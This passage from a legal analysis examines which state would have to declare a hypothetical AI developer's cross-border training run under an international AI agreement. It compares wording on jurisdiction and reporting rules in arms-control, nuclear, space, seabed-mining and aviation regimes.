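| The subsidiary files with A itself | Weak, because the subsidiary is B's national | Forbid it to comply |
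| The parent makes the subsidiary stop the run | Weak if B wants the run to continue | Order the subsidiary to continue, or put an administrator in charge |

If the subsidiary were a branch, A could address the order to the parent's own staff in B. But B could still forbid people on its territory to send the records.

A can reduce its dependence on B by making the parent keep its own records of every large run in the group. Similarly, under the American law against bribing foreign officials, parents must supervise their subsidiaries incorporated abroad and keep accurate records, though Lowenfeld notes that Congress did not apply the ban to those subsidiaries themselves. If Firm X's parent had to receive the main figures before a run began, a later order from B to withhold them would come too late.

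Since A and B are both parties to the agreement, they could also promise not to block each other's requests for the information that a declaration contains. France's blocking statute already makes an exception for treaties. But the agreement would have to mention subsidiaries explicitly. The Security Council's sanctions against Rhodesia bound every member state but covered only activities by those states' "nationals or in their territories". Britain and the United States didn't extend their own rules to the South African subsidiaries of their oil companies, and Rhodesia's consumption of petroleum products almost doubled while the sanctions were in force.

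## The words "jurisdiction or control" in arms-control treaties and draft AI agreements

The Rhodesia sanctions missed the oil companies' South African subsidiaries partly because of a few words in the resolutions, and an AI agreement could easily have the same weakness. Arms-control treaties often use some version of the phrase "jurisdiction or control" to define which activities a state must answer for. The phrase mostly ties a state's duties to places, so it suits weapons and factories better than it suits Firm X, whose researchers are in one country and whose computers are in two others. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention discussed this problem at length but could not agree on how to treat companies abroad. The most detailed draft treaty on AI uses only the word "jurisdiction" and does not define it.

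### Places, property and people in three treaties

The 1963 test-ban treaty has the simplest version of the wording. Each party must prevent nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water "at any place under its jurisdiction or control".

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is worded more loosely. Each party must prevent the production and possession of biological weapons within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Because the clause omits the word "place", it might cover a company under a state's authority wherever the company works. Dahlitz found the wording hard to interpret in 1992, when no court had tested it. The negotiating history counts against the wide reading. The socialist states reportedly proposed removing the territorial limits, and other governments refused, arguing that a state could not be responsible for unauthorised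 acts in places where it had no jurisdiction or control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention splits the phrase into several parts. Its clauses on jurisdiction appeared in a late negotiating text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), before governments signed the treaty in January 1993.

| Clause | What the state must do | What connects the state to it |
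|---|---|---|
| Articles I and III | Declare and destroy chemical weapons and the plants that made them | The state owns or possesses them, or they are in a place under its jurisdiction or control |
| Article VI | Ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes | The chemicals are on its territory or in another place under its jurisdiction or control |
| Article VII(1)(a) | Prohibit people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do | They are on its territory or in another place under its jurisdiction |
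| Article VII(1)(b) | Not permit forbidden activities | The activity is in a place under its control |
| Article VII(1)(c) | Extend its criminal law to forbidden activities | A person with its nationality carries them out, anywhere |

A state's jurisdiction mainly covers its territory. Gestri also includes its territorial sea and the ships and aircraft registered in that state. If someone trained a model on a ship in the open ocean, a similar clause in an AI agreement would make the flag state responsible. The chemical weapons text doesn't define a place under a state's control, but Gestri takes it to mean a place the state holds in fact, such as occupied territory or a military base abroad.

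"Control" here means a government's control of a place, not a parent company's control of a subsidiary. Firm X's parent controls the subsidiary in B, but state A doesn't control any place in B. The words "jurisdiction or control" would therefore not make A responsible for the subsidiary's training run unless A had jurisdiction over it for some other reason.

Articles VI and VII(1)(a) look alike but could give different answers for Firm X. Under Article VI, the chemicals have to be on the state's territory. If computers took the place of chemicals, C would have a duty and B would not. Under Article VII(1)(a), the person or company has to be on the territory. The researchers are in B when they start the machines in C and D, so B might be responsible for the whole run. (The clause could also mean that the activity itself has to happen on the territory. Gestri treats it as territorial but does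 not discuss a case where someone sets off an activity in another country.)

Articles I and III also apply to weapons that a state "owns or possesses", wherever they are, so two states can have duties over the same weapons. Article III divides those duties between them. If one state keeps chemical weapons at a base in another, the host reports their presence but leaves them out of its detailed inventory, and the state that owns them has to give the exact location and quantities.

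An AI agreement could adapt this division of work. C would notify the registry that computers on its territory were working on a run, and B would file the full declaration. A notice without a matching declaration would show that a state had failed to file. But the chemical weapons rule covers only weapons that belong to governments, so negotiators would have to extend it to private firms.

### Why the chemical weapons treaty leaves out companies abroad

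In most disputes about jurisdiction, one state claims a right to regulate something abroad and another objects. Gestri, citing Koplow's 1990 article *Long Arms and Chemical Arms*, explains that the question in the chemical weapons talks was instead how far a treaty should oblige states to regulate abroad. A wide obligation would probably have made the treaty more effective, but it would also have written into the treaty the kind of jurisdiction that several governments had long opposed.

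The chairman of the negotiating committee consulted delegations, and a working paper attached to the committee's August 1991 report records their views. Delegations generally accepted that a state has authority over all people and companies on its territory. They disagreed about conduct abroad, including how far governments were "able and/or willing" to pass criminal laws for their nationals there. The working paper mentioned both people and companies when discussing conduct abroad.

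The 1990 draft had no provision on nationals abroad. The 1991 draft required states to extend their criminal law to forbidden activities anywhere in the world, but only when a "natural person" (a human being, not a company) carried them out. Only the two territorial clauses covered companies. The final treaty has the same arrangement.

Gestri also considered whether states could rely on something other than nationality. Some governments claim authority over acts abroad that threaten their security or harm their citizens, but other governments often contest these claims. Any state may punish a few crimes, such as piracy, wherever they happen. Gestri thought it unrealistic to add chemical weapons to that list, because customary international law still allowed states to produce them. No general rule of international law forbids large training runs today either, so an AI agreement that reached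 beyond its parties' territory would probably have to rely on nationality too.

The United States, which had made the widest claims of jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries, was cautious about making such claims where chemical weapons were concerned. Gestri mentions a 1989 Senate hearing at which a senior State Department official seemed to rule out applying American sanctions outside the country to firms that helped chemical weapons spread.

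Dahlitz thinks negotiators leave such wording vague at least partly on purpose. She attributes this to general international law being too unclear about conduct abroad, not to a lack of commitment. In most fields of law, states try to take on as little responsibility as possible, but in arms control they often want every state, themselves included, to take on more, because each benefits if the treaty works.

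### How a company could avoid the treaty

Gestri argued in 1991 that the omission would let companies from member states evade the treaty by doing forbidden work in states that hadn't joined. He thought this a realistic danger because companies in developing countries, particularly India, that were controlled by Western owners had reportedly sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states.

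To cover branches, which are part of their parent companies, he proposed a clause requiring each party to prohibit all companies incorporated under its laws from doing anything incompatible with the treaty anywhere in the world. He expected no special objections, because the clause would apply the ordinary nationality principle.

Gestri was much less certain about subsidiaries, which have their own nationality under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*. Governments that had resisted American claims over subsidiaries were unlikely to accept the same claims in a disarmament treaty. Yet treating parent and subsidiary as strictly separate could defeat the treaty's purpose. Gestri asked whether states should have a duty to disregard this separation when a company was using a subsidiary to evade the rules, but did not answer the question.

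Under Gestri's clause, Firm X could choose whether A is responsible for a run in D, the state outside the agreement, by changing its paperwork. If the parent in A opened a branch in D and the branch launched the run, A would be responsible. If the parent set up a subsidiary there instead, A would have no duty under the clause, and no other state would have one on the basis of nationality.

Dahlitz calls a related practice "treaty laundering". In her example, a company gets a licence to export goods with no military use and sends them to its subsidiary in another member state. The subsidiary adds components that make the goods usable in a weapon and ships everything to a non-member. Each member state can point out that the other was involved, and it isn't clear that either has broken the treaty.

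Another of Dahlitz's examples is closer to the case of an AI developer. A member state hosts only a well-organised office, which coordinates supplies from companies in several other member states for a weapons system in a non-member. She asks whether the treaty gives the suppliers' governments a right to inquire into what the office is doing. B's researchers are in a similar position when they coordinate computers in C and D. C knows that its machines are in use, but it may need B's help to find out what the run is for. The agreement could give each party with a link to a run the right to question the others.

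### Dahlitz's three categories of responsibility

Dahlitz proposed that a state's duty to act abroad should depend on whose interests it is serving:

| Category | When it applies | Within other parties to the treaty | Within states outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A state pursues its own interests or owes an ordinary duty to another state | It acts abroad as far as the treaty clearly allows | It acts sparingly, and only with an obvious link such as territory or nationality |
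| II | A state owes the duty to the whole international community | It applies the treaty abroad even if this duplicates the host's own rules | It uses every means available at home, even against the host's wishes, but respects the host's territory and independence |
| III | The Security Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace | Its responsibility has no general limit | The same |

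The categories help explain a dispute over the Rhodesia sanctions. Switzerland said it could not act against certain companies registered there for what they did abroad, because a state could apply its laws only on its own territory. In 1973 the UN's Legal Counsel replied that a state may regulate its nationals and companies abroad as long as it imposes the penalties at home. Dahlitz thinks both positions can be correct, Switzerland's when a state is pursuing ordinary commercial interests and the Legal Counsel's when it is carrying out a duty owed to everyone.

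For Firm X, Category II would give A and B good grounds to demand figures on the computing in D, even if D objected. They could fine the parent or the subsidiary for refusing, but could not send inspectors to D. Under Category I they would have weaker grounds, though B could still regulate the subsidiary as its national.

It is unclear which category an AI agreement would fall into. Dahlitz had weapons of mass destruction in mind, and she counts a treaty duty as owed to the international community only if it has wide support. A regional treaty would not justify encroaching on states outside the region. She also warns that countries may see export restrictions as a way for richer competitors to protect their industries. D could say the same of an AI agreement with only a few parties, especially if D's data centres were a large part of its plans for growth.

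Dahlitz proposed these categories herself and admits that they rest on very little case law. In 1992 she saw an "emerging consensus" that states could take on wider duties abroad. She expected later treaties to imitate the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention did not extend such duties to companies. Its negotiators accepted a much smaller step than her Category II would support.

### What states have put into their own laws

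The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, tracks how many members have carried out even this limited duty. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that by 31 July 2025, 132 of the 193 members had fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad and another 9 had done so in part. The other 52 had no such law on record, 28 years after the treaty came into force. The number of members that had fully extended their law was 131 a year earlier and 122 in 2013.

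OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) defines the number as a count of states whose criminal law reaches "natural persons" of their nationality anywhere. A state can meet this measure in full while its companies' foreign operations are completely unregulated. The count also relies on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally kept the earlier entry for those that didn't.

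Some states have passed most of the necessary laws but not the one that covers conduct abroad. In the 2024 table, Bahrain and Ecuador had adopted every other initial measure, including definitions, rules on reporting chemical transfers, and penalties. Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore not assume that a state with good domestic rules also has rules for conduct abroad.

States may do more than the treaty requires. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* applies to Indian citizens abroad and to the foreign "associates, branches or subsidiaries" of companies registered or incorporated in India. This closes, at least on paper, the gap that Gestri found nine years earlier. It may go further, because an associate could be a company that the Indian firm doesn't control. The Act's list of definitions doesn't explain the term.

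The Indian law covers reporting as well as prohibited acts. India's National Authority, which files the country's declarations with the OPCW, can require a person to supply information about listed chemicals, and the law forbids knowingly giving false information. If A passed a similar law for AI, it could claim the power to demand a declaration from Firm X's subsidiary in B, but B could still forbid the subsidiary to answer.

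According to Dahlitz, a 1990 amendment to Germany's War Weapons Control Act punishes exporters who promote the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons anywhere, whether intentionally or through gross negligence. The offence is the exporter's own contribution, so the German authorities don't have to establish the nationality of the foreign company that receives the help. C could likewise make a data-centre operator responsible for knowingly supplying computing to an undeclared run.

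If a common text leaves companies' foreign operations to national law, states are likely to treat them differently. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council ordered sanctions that every member state had to apply. Dahlitz compares how some of them did so:

- The American order covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches.
- The British order covered bodies incorporated under British law.
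- French rules on financial dealings excluded the foreign branches and subsidiaries of French financial institutions.

The French rules therefore did not cover a French bank's branch abroad, while the American rules covered an American bank's branch in the same city. These governments were allies acting quickly against the same country, and their rules still differed in scope. Firms training AI models would have at least as much reason as banks to look for the state with the narrowest rule.

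### How the draft AI agreements use "jurisdiction"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Article II of its draft treaty defines twenty terms, including "training run" and "H100-equivalent", but not "jurisdiction", which seems to have several meanings in the later articles.

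Under Article I, each party must prevent superintelligence from being developed within its "borders and jurisdictions". The use of both words suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders. Article V requires each party to ensure that all large groups of chips "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. Here "jurisdiction" most naturally means a place. Article IV, which contains the duty to report training runs, concerns any "entity" within a party's jurisdiction. An entity can be within a state's jurisdiction because of its location or its nationality.

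Firm X's subsidiary is clearly within B's jurisdiction under Article IV, whether judged by where it is incorporated or by where it works. The parent is within A's. In the pipeline dispute, the American and European governments disagreed about whether a subsidiary is also within the jurisdiction of its parent's state. If a treaty left "jurisdiction" undefined, each party could keep its own interpretation, and the dispute might begin only after a run had gone unreported.

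The reporting rules also seem to be written for runs that happen in one place. They require inspectors from the United States and China to be physically present at "the training facility" and to approve the run in writing. Firm X has two facilities, and one is in a state that hasn't joined the agreement.

Two other provisions of the draft would help with a run like this. The definition of a chip cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", even if they aren't in the same building. Firm X's computers in C and D could therefore count as one cluster, which would make it harder for C to treat its share as a separate, smaller activity. The draft also requires a party that discovers a run above the permitted limits to report and halt it, and this clause doesn't mention jurisdiction. If A learned of the run from the parent company, A would apparently have to report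 it even if B should have done so. A couldn't halt computers in C or D by itself, so the clause works better as a back-up duty to report than as a duty to stop a run.

(Under the draft's own limits, Firm X could not do the run at all. It would use 300 times as much computing as the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The wording would matter just as much in an agreement with higher limits.)

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than individual firms. It would check whether a state's regulation met international standards, and other states would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. This reduces the need to assign every run to a state, because the organisation would judge the regulator's general performance. But to decide whether B's regulation is good enough,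 the organisation would still have to know whether B is supposed to regulate computing that its companies rent in D. Trade partners would also have to decide whether Firm X's model came from B, where the researchers are, or from D, which presumably has no certificate.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would have to undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were too high. For a run like Firm X's, the network would need to choose a lead institute. An institute in B could question the staff, while one in C would be closer to some of the machines.

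Belfield's list is not a treaty text, but a declaration based on it would already contain some of the facts that show which states are connected to the run. An agreement could add the name and place of incorporation of the company launching the run. The registry could then notify every connected party, including those that hadn't filed anything.

### Firm X under the different wordings

The table below applies possible clauses to Firm X's run. D has no duty in any row because it is not a party.

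| Duty in the agreement | State or states that must declare | What they declare |
|---|---|---|
| Report computing done in places under the party's jurisdiction | None, since C's share is below the threshold | Nothing |
| Report any run that uses computers in such places | C | The whole run |
| Make people and companies on the territory report the runs they carry out | B, and perhaps A if the parent helps to direct the run | The whole run |
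| Make companies incorporated there report their runs anywhere, including those of branches | B | The whole run |
| The same, but including foreign subsidiaries, as in India's law | A and B | The whole run, twice |
| Extend criminal law to citizens abroad | None | Nothing, although a citizen might commit an offence |

Under the loosest reading of "jurisdiction", each party considers only the computing on its own territory, and the run goes undeclared. Under the strictest, a party has jurisdiction if the run uses its territory in any way or if one of its companies, including a foreign subsidiary, carries it out, so A, B and C must all declare the same run. A treaty that doesn't define "jurisdiction" could support either result for the same firm and computers.

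The last row shows why Article VII(1)(c) of the chemical weapons treaty would be a poor model for a duty to declare training runs. If a researcher in B is a citizen of A, A could punish that researcher for taking part in a forbidden run. But a permitted run doesn't obviously become a forbidden activity because nobody declares it, and it would be odd to make each researcher's home state responsible for the company's declarations. The clause could support a ban on certain runs, but the duty to declare needs to fall on a company.

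Gestri's clause on incorporated companies gives the neatest result in the table, but it depends on the subsidiary staying in B. Suppose Firm X moved the subsidiary, its researchers and all the computers to D and kept only the parent in A. The wordings that rely on territory would then produce no declaration. Neither would Gestri's clause, because a company incorporated in D would be carrying out the run. Only the Indian approach would still make a party responsible. A would have to obtain the figures through the parent, and Dahlitz makes any such duty conditional on the state having the legal means to carry it out. The agreement would therefore have to add "subsidiaries" to its definition of jurisdiction and also oblige A to make parent companies collect the figures in advance.

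## How working treaties pick the state that reports on a private operator

Laws like India's, which follow a company's subsidiaries abroad, are unusual, but governments still get reports about private operators in several industries. The regimes for chemical plants, nuclear research, space objects, seabed mining and airlines each use a different rule to pick the reporting state. The chemical rule is the clearest of the five for a factory and probably the worst for Firm X. The airline rule fits a training run best, mainly because it doesn't depend on where the activity happens.

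### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state where a chemical plant is located declares it, regardless of who owns it. Article VII, which deals with nationals abroad, does not affect this. The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the detailed rules. For chemicals in Schedule 2, the second of the treaty's three lists, a declaration must give the plant site's name, the owner or company running it, the exact address and the number of declared plants there. The German company BASF, for example, has large works at Antwerp in Belgium and Geismar in Louisiana. If either handles enough of a listed chemical, Belgium or the United States declares the site, and Germany does not have to file anything.

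Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company reports to its host government, which reports to the OPCW. India's National Authority (NACWC), in its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, asks companies for an initial declaration and then annual ones. The duty covers any site with a plant that produced, processed or consumed a Schedule 2 chemical above the limit in any of three calendar years, or expects to. The US implementing act lets the government require companies to admit inspectors as well as file reports (Federal Register, 1999). The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) advises governments on how to report, so that declarations from different countries are comparable.

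The host state can also help check the declaration, because the plant is on its territory. According to UK government guidance (2016), the main aim of an inspection is to verify what the site has declared, and inspectors may visit most declared industrial facilities.

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* counts any movement of chemicals to or from a facility outside the United States as an export or import, even if one company owns both the sending and receiving facilities. Both governments should then have a record of the shipment, and the OPCW can compare the two records.

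### Why a plant is easier to place than a training run

Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a plant site as a local group of one or more plants under one operational control. A chemical works is normally both local and under one operational control. Firm X's run meets the second condition, because the team in B controls all of it, but it is not local, because the computers are in C and D.

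The difference matters because two sites that each do half the computing for a training run produce one model trained with all of it. If two plants each make a small amount of a chemical, a government that ignores both misses only two small stocks. Even then, the plants aren't left out completely, because states also report national totals for Schedule 2 chemicals. The limit for a Schedule 2 chemical applies to each plant, and a similar limit for each data centre would again leave C with nothing to declare.

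At a chemical works, the equipment, chemicals, staff and records are normally all in one place, so an inspector who doubts a figure can ask the manager and then look at the tank. For Firm X's run, those two steps would have to happen in different countries. Unlike a chemical plant, a training run can also move within the year. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault, and they could resume at a different site, so the host of a run could change twice in a month.

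The plant-site rule would still work well for declaring data centres. Host states could list their large sites and admit inspectors. A duty to declare the training run needs a different rule, which could borrow the idea of recording transfers. If C had to name every foreign site that its computers exchanged training updates with, its declaration would include the site in D even though D declares nothing.

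### Nuclear research with and without government backing

The Additional Protocol is an agreement a state can sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to supplement its ordinary nuclear inspections. It requires reports on some research that involves no nuclear material, such as work on equipment for enriching uranium. This makes it a closer parallel to an AI agreement than the chemical treaty is, because research, like AI training, is easy to move and hard to see from outside.

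The protocol has separate rules for government-backed and private research. Article 2.a(i) of Slovenia's protocol, which the legal publisher Tax-Fin-Lex reproduces, covers the government-backed kind. It requires Slovenia to describe and give the location of relevant research "carried out anywhere" that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that is carried out on its behalf. A laboratory abroad that works on a Slovenian government contract therefore belongs in Slovenia's declaration. "Controlled" again refers to control by the state, not by a parent company.

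Article 2.b(i) covers research without such government backing, and it is weaker. It applies only to research inside the state's territory on the most sensitive subjects, chiefly enrichment and reprocessing. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, whereas Article 2.a(i) requires the state to provide it.

Laser enrichment shows how the two clauses divide the reporting of a multinational project. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed the technology near Sydney. Global Laser Enrichment, which Silex owns with the Canadian uranium company Cameco, is working on it in North Carolina. Australia or Canada would have to report the American work only if its own government funded, authorised or controlled it. Otherwise the United States reports the work as the host, unless it uses its right to leave out activities of direct national security significance,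 an exception that the standard protocol doesn't contain.

Governments collect the information and send it to the IAEA. Article 2 of the Additional Protocol sets the content of these declarations and Article 3 sets the timing, and the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) covers both. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates each May. By March 2002, 61 states had signed a protocol, according to a State Department analysis from that year, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. More than 140 now have one in force. This is good evidence that states will accept a duty to report research, but not that they find all the private research on their territory, which outsiders can't check because the declarations are confidential.

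The words "specifically authorised" are probably the most useful for an AI agreement. Suppose B required a licence for every large training run and gave one to Firm X's subsidiary. Under a clause modelled on Article 2.a(i), B would have to declare the whole run, including the computing in D, because location would no longer matter. If B had no licensing system, it would have only the weaker duty, and Firm X could argue that the computing was not taking place in B. The same clause would also require a government to declare a run it paid for on rented computers abroad, which none of the connecting factors based on companies would do reliably.

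The rule also discourages governments from licensing runs, because a government that licenses them takes on a bigger reporting duty than one that doesn't. So an agreement with this rule should probably oblige all its parties to license large runs.

### One registering state for each space object

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. The "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise a company's activities. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", so this could be the state where the company is incorporated, the one it launches from, or both.

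The Registration Convention of the 1970s is more precise about which state reports. The text published by the FAA, the American launch regulator, defines a launching state as one that launches an object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility is used for the launch. A single launch can easily have three or four launching states, and Article II requires them to decide jointly which one will register the object. That state enters the object in a national registry and gives the United Nations basic facts such as the date and place of launch, the orbit and the object's general purpose.

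Sea Launch was a hard case for these definitions. From 1999 to 2014 it launched satellites from a converted oil platform in the Pacific. Its original owners were Boeing and one Russian, one Norwegian and two Ukrainian companies. The partnership was registered in the Cayman Islands, and the platform sailed under the Liberian flag. International waters are no state's territory, and it is debatable whether a platform with a Liberian flag is a Liberian "facility". A customer's home state could also be a launching state if that state had procured the launch. In practice the United States licensed the launches, so at least one government supervised them, but not everyone would have picked the United States from the treaties alone.

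Even so, registration works fairly well. States have registered nearly nine-tenths of the satellites and other functional spacecraft ever launched, according to the United Nations space office. It helps that a satellite is expensive, that other countries can see it on radar, and that its owner usually wants a state to back it. A training run is also expensive, but it lacks the other two advantages.

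Some of the space rules would still suit Firm X. The Registration Convention counts component parts and the launch vehicle as part of the space object, so a satellite with parts from five countries is still one object with one registration. An AI agreement could similarly define a training run as all the computing that goes into one model, wherever it happens.

The other useful feature is that all the launching states remain jointly liable for damage under the Liability Convention of 1972, even after they choose one state to register the object. For Firm X, A, B and C could agree that B would file the declaration, while A and C stayed responsible if B failed to. This would avoid the triple count without relying on one government alone.

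The convention has no fallback if the states can't agree. Each might want the role or, more probably, prefer that another state take it. A satellite can remain unregistered for months without much harm, but a three-month dispute over a three-month training run would make the declaration useless. An AI agreement would therefore need a deadline and a default state.

### Sponsors for seabed mining

A company that wants to mine the deep seabed beyond national waters needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains the sponsorship rule. The company's state of nationality must sponsor it. If another state or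 its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it as well.

No state has to sponsor a mining company. The Chamber pointed out that nationality and control are not enough under the convention, and that the state must deliberately decide to sponsor. This differs from the other four regimes. A company that no state sponsors can't get a contract, so it can't lawfully start mining, whereas a gap in a duty to declare usually means that the activity goes ahead and nobody hears about it.

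According to ITLOS, the sponsor has a duty of due diligence. It must make its best efforts, through suitable laws and administrative measures, to get the company to obey the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge improves. A sponsor that has done what is reasonably appropriate is not liable for damage that the company causes. Applied to Firm X, this would make B responsible for having a reporting law and checking compliance, but not for every false figure from the subsidiary that it failed to detect. That seems a fair standard for a state that can't inspect the computers itself.

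The contractors also deal directly with the Authority, which can demand information from them under their contracts. The sponsor's main document is the certificate of sponsorship, and the sponsor still has duties after signing it.

The convention never defines "effective control". In *Effective control*, a discussion paper for the Authority, Whomersley (2023), a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, finds no explanation of the term in the negotiating records. He describes an economic reading, in which control belongs to whoever ultimately owns or runs the company, and a regulatory reading, in which it belongs to the state that regulates the company.

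Whomersley expects the regulatory reading to prevail, because ITLOS took that approach to ships in the 2014 *Virginia G* case. The ship flew Panama's flag and had Spanish owners. The tribunal looked at whether Panama inspected the ship and required the proper documents, and attached no importance to who owned it. He argues that similar words in the same convention should have the same meaning.

The wording of the seabed rules weakens this argument, because they refer to control by another state "or its nationals", and private nationals can own companies but don't regulate them. On the regulatory reading, the requirement for an additional sponsor would also rarely apply, since the state that incorporates a company usually regulates it too. Whomersley himself concludes that "effective" was meant to capture who controls a company in practice as well as on paper, which fits the economic reading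 at least as well as the regulatory one.

An AI agreement that uses economic control should define it. Whomersley collects several definitions that drafters could copy. French law presumes that someone with over 40% of the votes controls a company if nobody else has a larger share. European airline rules define control as "decisive influence", whether through shares, contracts or the right to use a company's assets. Under Chinese company law, an "actual controller" may own no shares. A registry would find the French presumption easiest to apply, but the Chinese definition would be the hardest to evade.

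### The Metals Company's American application

The Metals Company, a Canadian group, has shown how a firm unhappy with the regime can look for another state. Nauru sponsors one of its subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors another. On the economic reading of "effective control", Canada should arguably have sponsored both as well, since a Canadian company owns them. In its 2011 opinion, the ITLOS Chamber warned about companies from rich countries that set up subsidiaries in developing ones in the hope of lighter regulation, and it called such states sponsors "of convenience".

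The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and its own law allows it to license American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up this licensing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes how The Metals Company soon announced that it would pursue commercial mining through its American subsidiary. Many people saw this as a way around the International Seabed Authority, which still hadn't finished its rules for commercial mining, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*.

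The Authority could not stop the American application, but it had contracts with the sister companies. In July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into whether any contractors were breaking their obligations. A committee singled out two, including NORI, for special attention. Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a campaign group's press release, counts 21 contractors with 31 exploration contracts. Two out of 21 is the closest thing to a compliance figure for the regime, though it counts suspected breaches rather than proven ones.

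NORI sued in June 2026, complaining that the inquiry was unfair. Its sponsor, Nauru (now officially Naoero), submitted a written statement, and the country's vice-president appeared at the hearing, according to the order by ITLOS (2026). In July the Chamber told the Authority to follow due process and give NORI the information it needed to answer the questions. It did not suspend the inquiry, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). A few days later, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, the Pacific news agency PINA reported.

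The group has therefore kept its contract under the international regime while seeking a licence outside it. American officials have certified the subsidiary's application to explore, and conservation groups challenged that certification in court in September. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December.

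The sponsorship rules gave Nauru no authority over the American company, which is neither its national nor under its control. The contract terms behind the inquiry, which ITLOS quotes, extend to a contractor's employees, subcontractors, agents and others working for it. They don't expressly mention parents or sister companies, so it is unclear whether the American subsidiary's actions can put NORI in breach. An AI agreement could avoid this uncertainty by requiring a developer that files declarations in one country to disclose its whole group's large training runs.

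An AI agreement may be harder to evade than the seabed rules. The seabed lies outside every state's territory, so a company can reach it with the support of one willing government. A developer that moved its training run to D would still need chips, which might have to come from a state in the agreement.

### A ranked list for airlines

International flights cross borders all day, and nobody tries to divide their emissions between the countries below. CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, instead assigns each airline to one state, which receives the figures for all its international flights. The rules are in Volume IV of Annex 16 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. They match each flight to an airline, normally by the code in the flight plan, and then match the airline to a state by trying three tests in order:

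1. If the airline has a three-letter designator from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), it belongs to the state that notified ICAO of the designator.
2. If it has no designator but holds an air operator certificate, which is a safety licence, it belongs to the state that issued the certificate.
3. If it has neither, it belongs to the state where it is registered as a legal entity.

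The order prevents two states from having the same duty, because the search stops at the first test that identifies a state. Tax rules use ordered lists for much the same reason.

IAG, a multinational parent company registered in Spain, owns British Airways, Iberia and Aer Lingus. Under CORSIA, British Airways reports to the United Kingdom, Iberia to Spain and Aer Lingus to Ireland. Neither the parent's ownership nor the route of a particular flight changes which state an airline reports to.

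This avoids the disputes about ownership that arise in other parts of aviation law. Treaties on landing rights usually require an airline to be "substantially owned and effectively controlled" by the state that nominates it or by that state's nationals, a formula that goes back to a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States. Whomersley notes that most of these treaties don't define the phrase and that ICAO admits states interpret it differently. Governments can tolerate such disputes when negotiating over valuable routes, but the same disputes would be a nuisance in annual emissions reporting.

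The airline hires an accredited verifier to check its report. Both the airline and the verifier send the result to the state, which roughly checks the figures itself and passes them to ICAO. This arrangement would help B, which can't enter the data centres in C or D. Firm X could pay an independent verifier to examine the computing records at both sites, but D could still refuse to let the verifier in.

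By 2024, 126 states had volunteered for the part of the scheme that makes airlines offset emissions, but the reporting duty applies to ICAO members generally. The number of volunteers doesn't measure how accurate their airlines' reports are.

CORSIA has a weakness that AI developers could exploit if an agreement copied it. An airline is exempt if its international flights emit no more than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and this limit applies to each operator separately. An airline and its wholly owned subsidiaries can report as one only if they are registered in the same state, so a group could in theory stay exempt by keeping several small airlines in different countries, each below the limit. For AI, the threshold should apply to the whole training run, so that a firm gains nothing by splitting the run between two subsidiaries.

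AI also has no equivalent of the designator or the safety certificate, so only the last of the three tests would work for Firm X today. Under that test B would report, because the subsidiary is registered there. An agreement could create the missing identifier by requiring each developer to register with one party and receive a number before its first large run. The developer would put that number in every contract for computers, much as an airline puts its code in every flight plan, and the data centres in C and D could include it in their own records.

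Developers might then register in whichever state has the most relaxed rules. Airlines have less freedom to do this, because the state that issues an airline's safety certificate has to supervise its operations and can ground it. A developer's registering state would need similar involvement. The simplest condition would be that the research team or the training records are on the state's territory, so that it can inspect and fine the developer.

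### Firm X under the five rules

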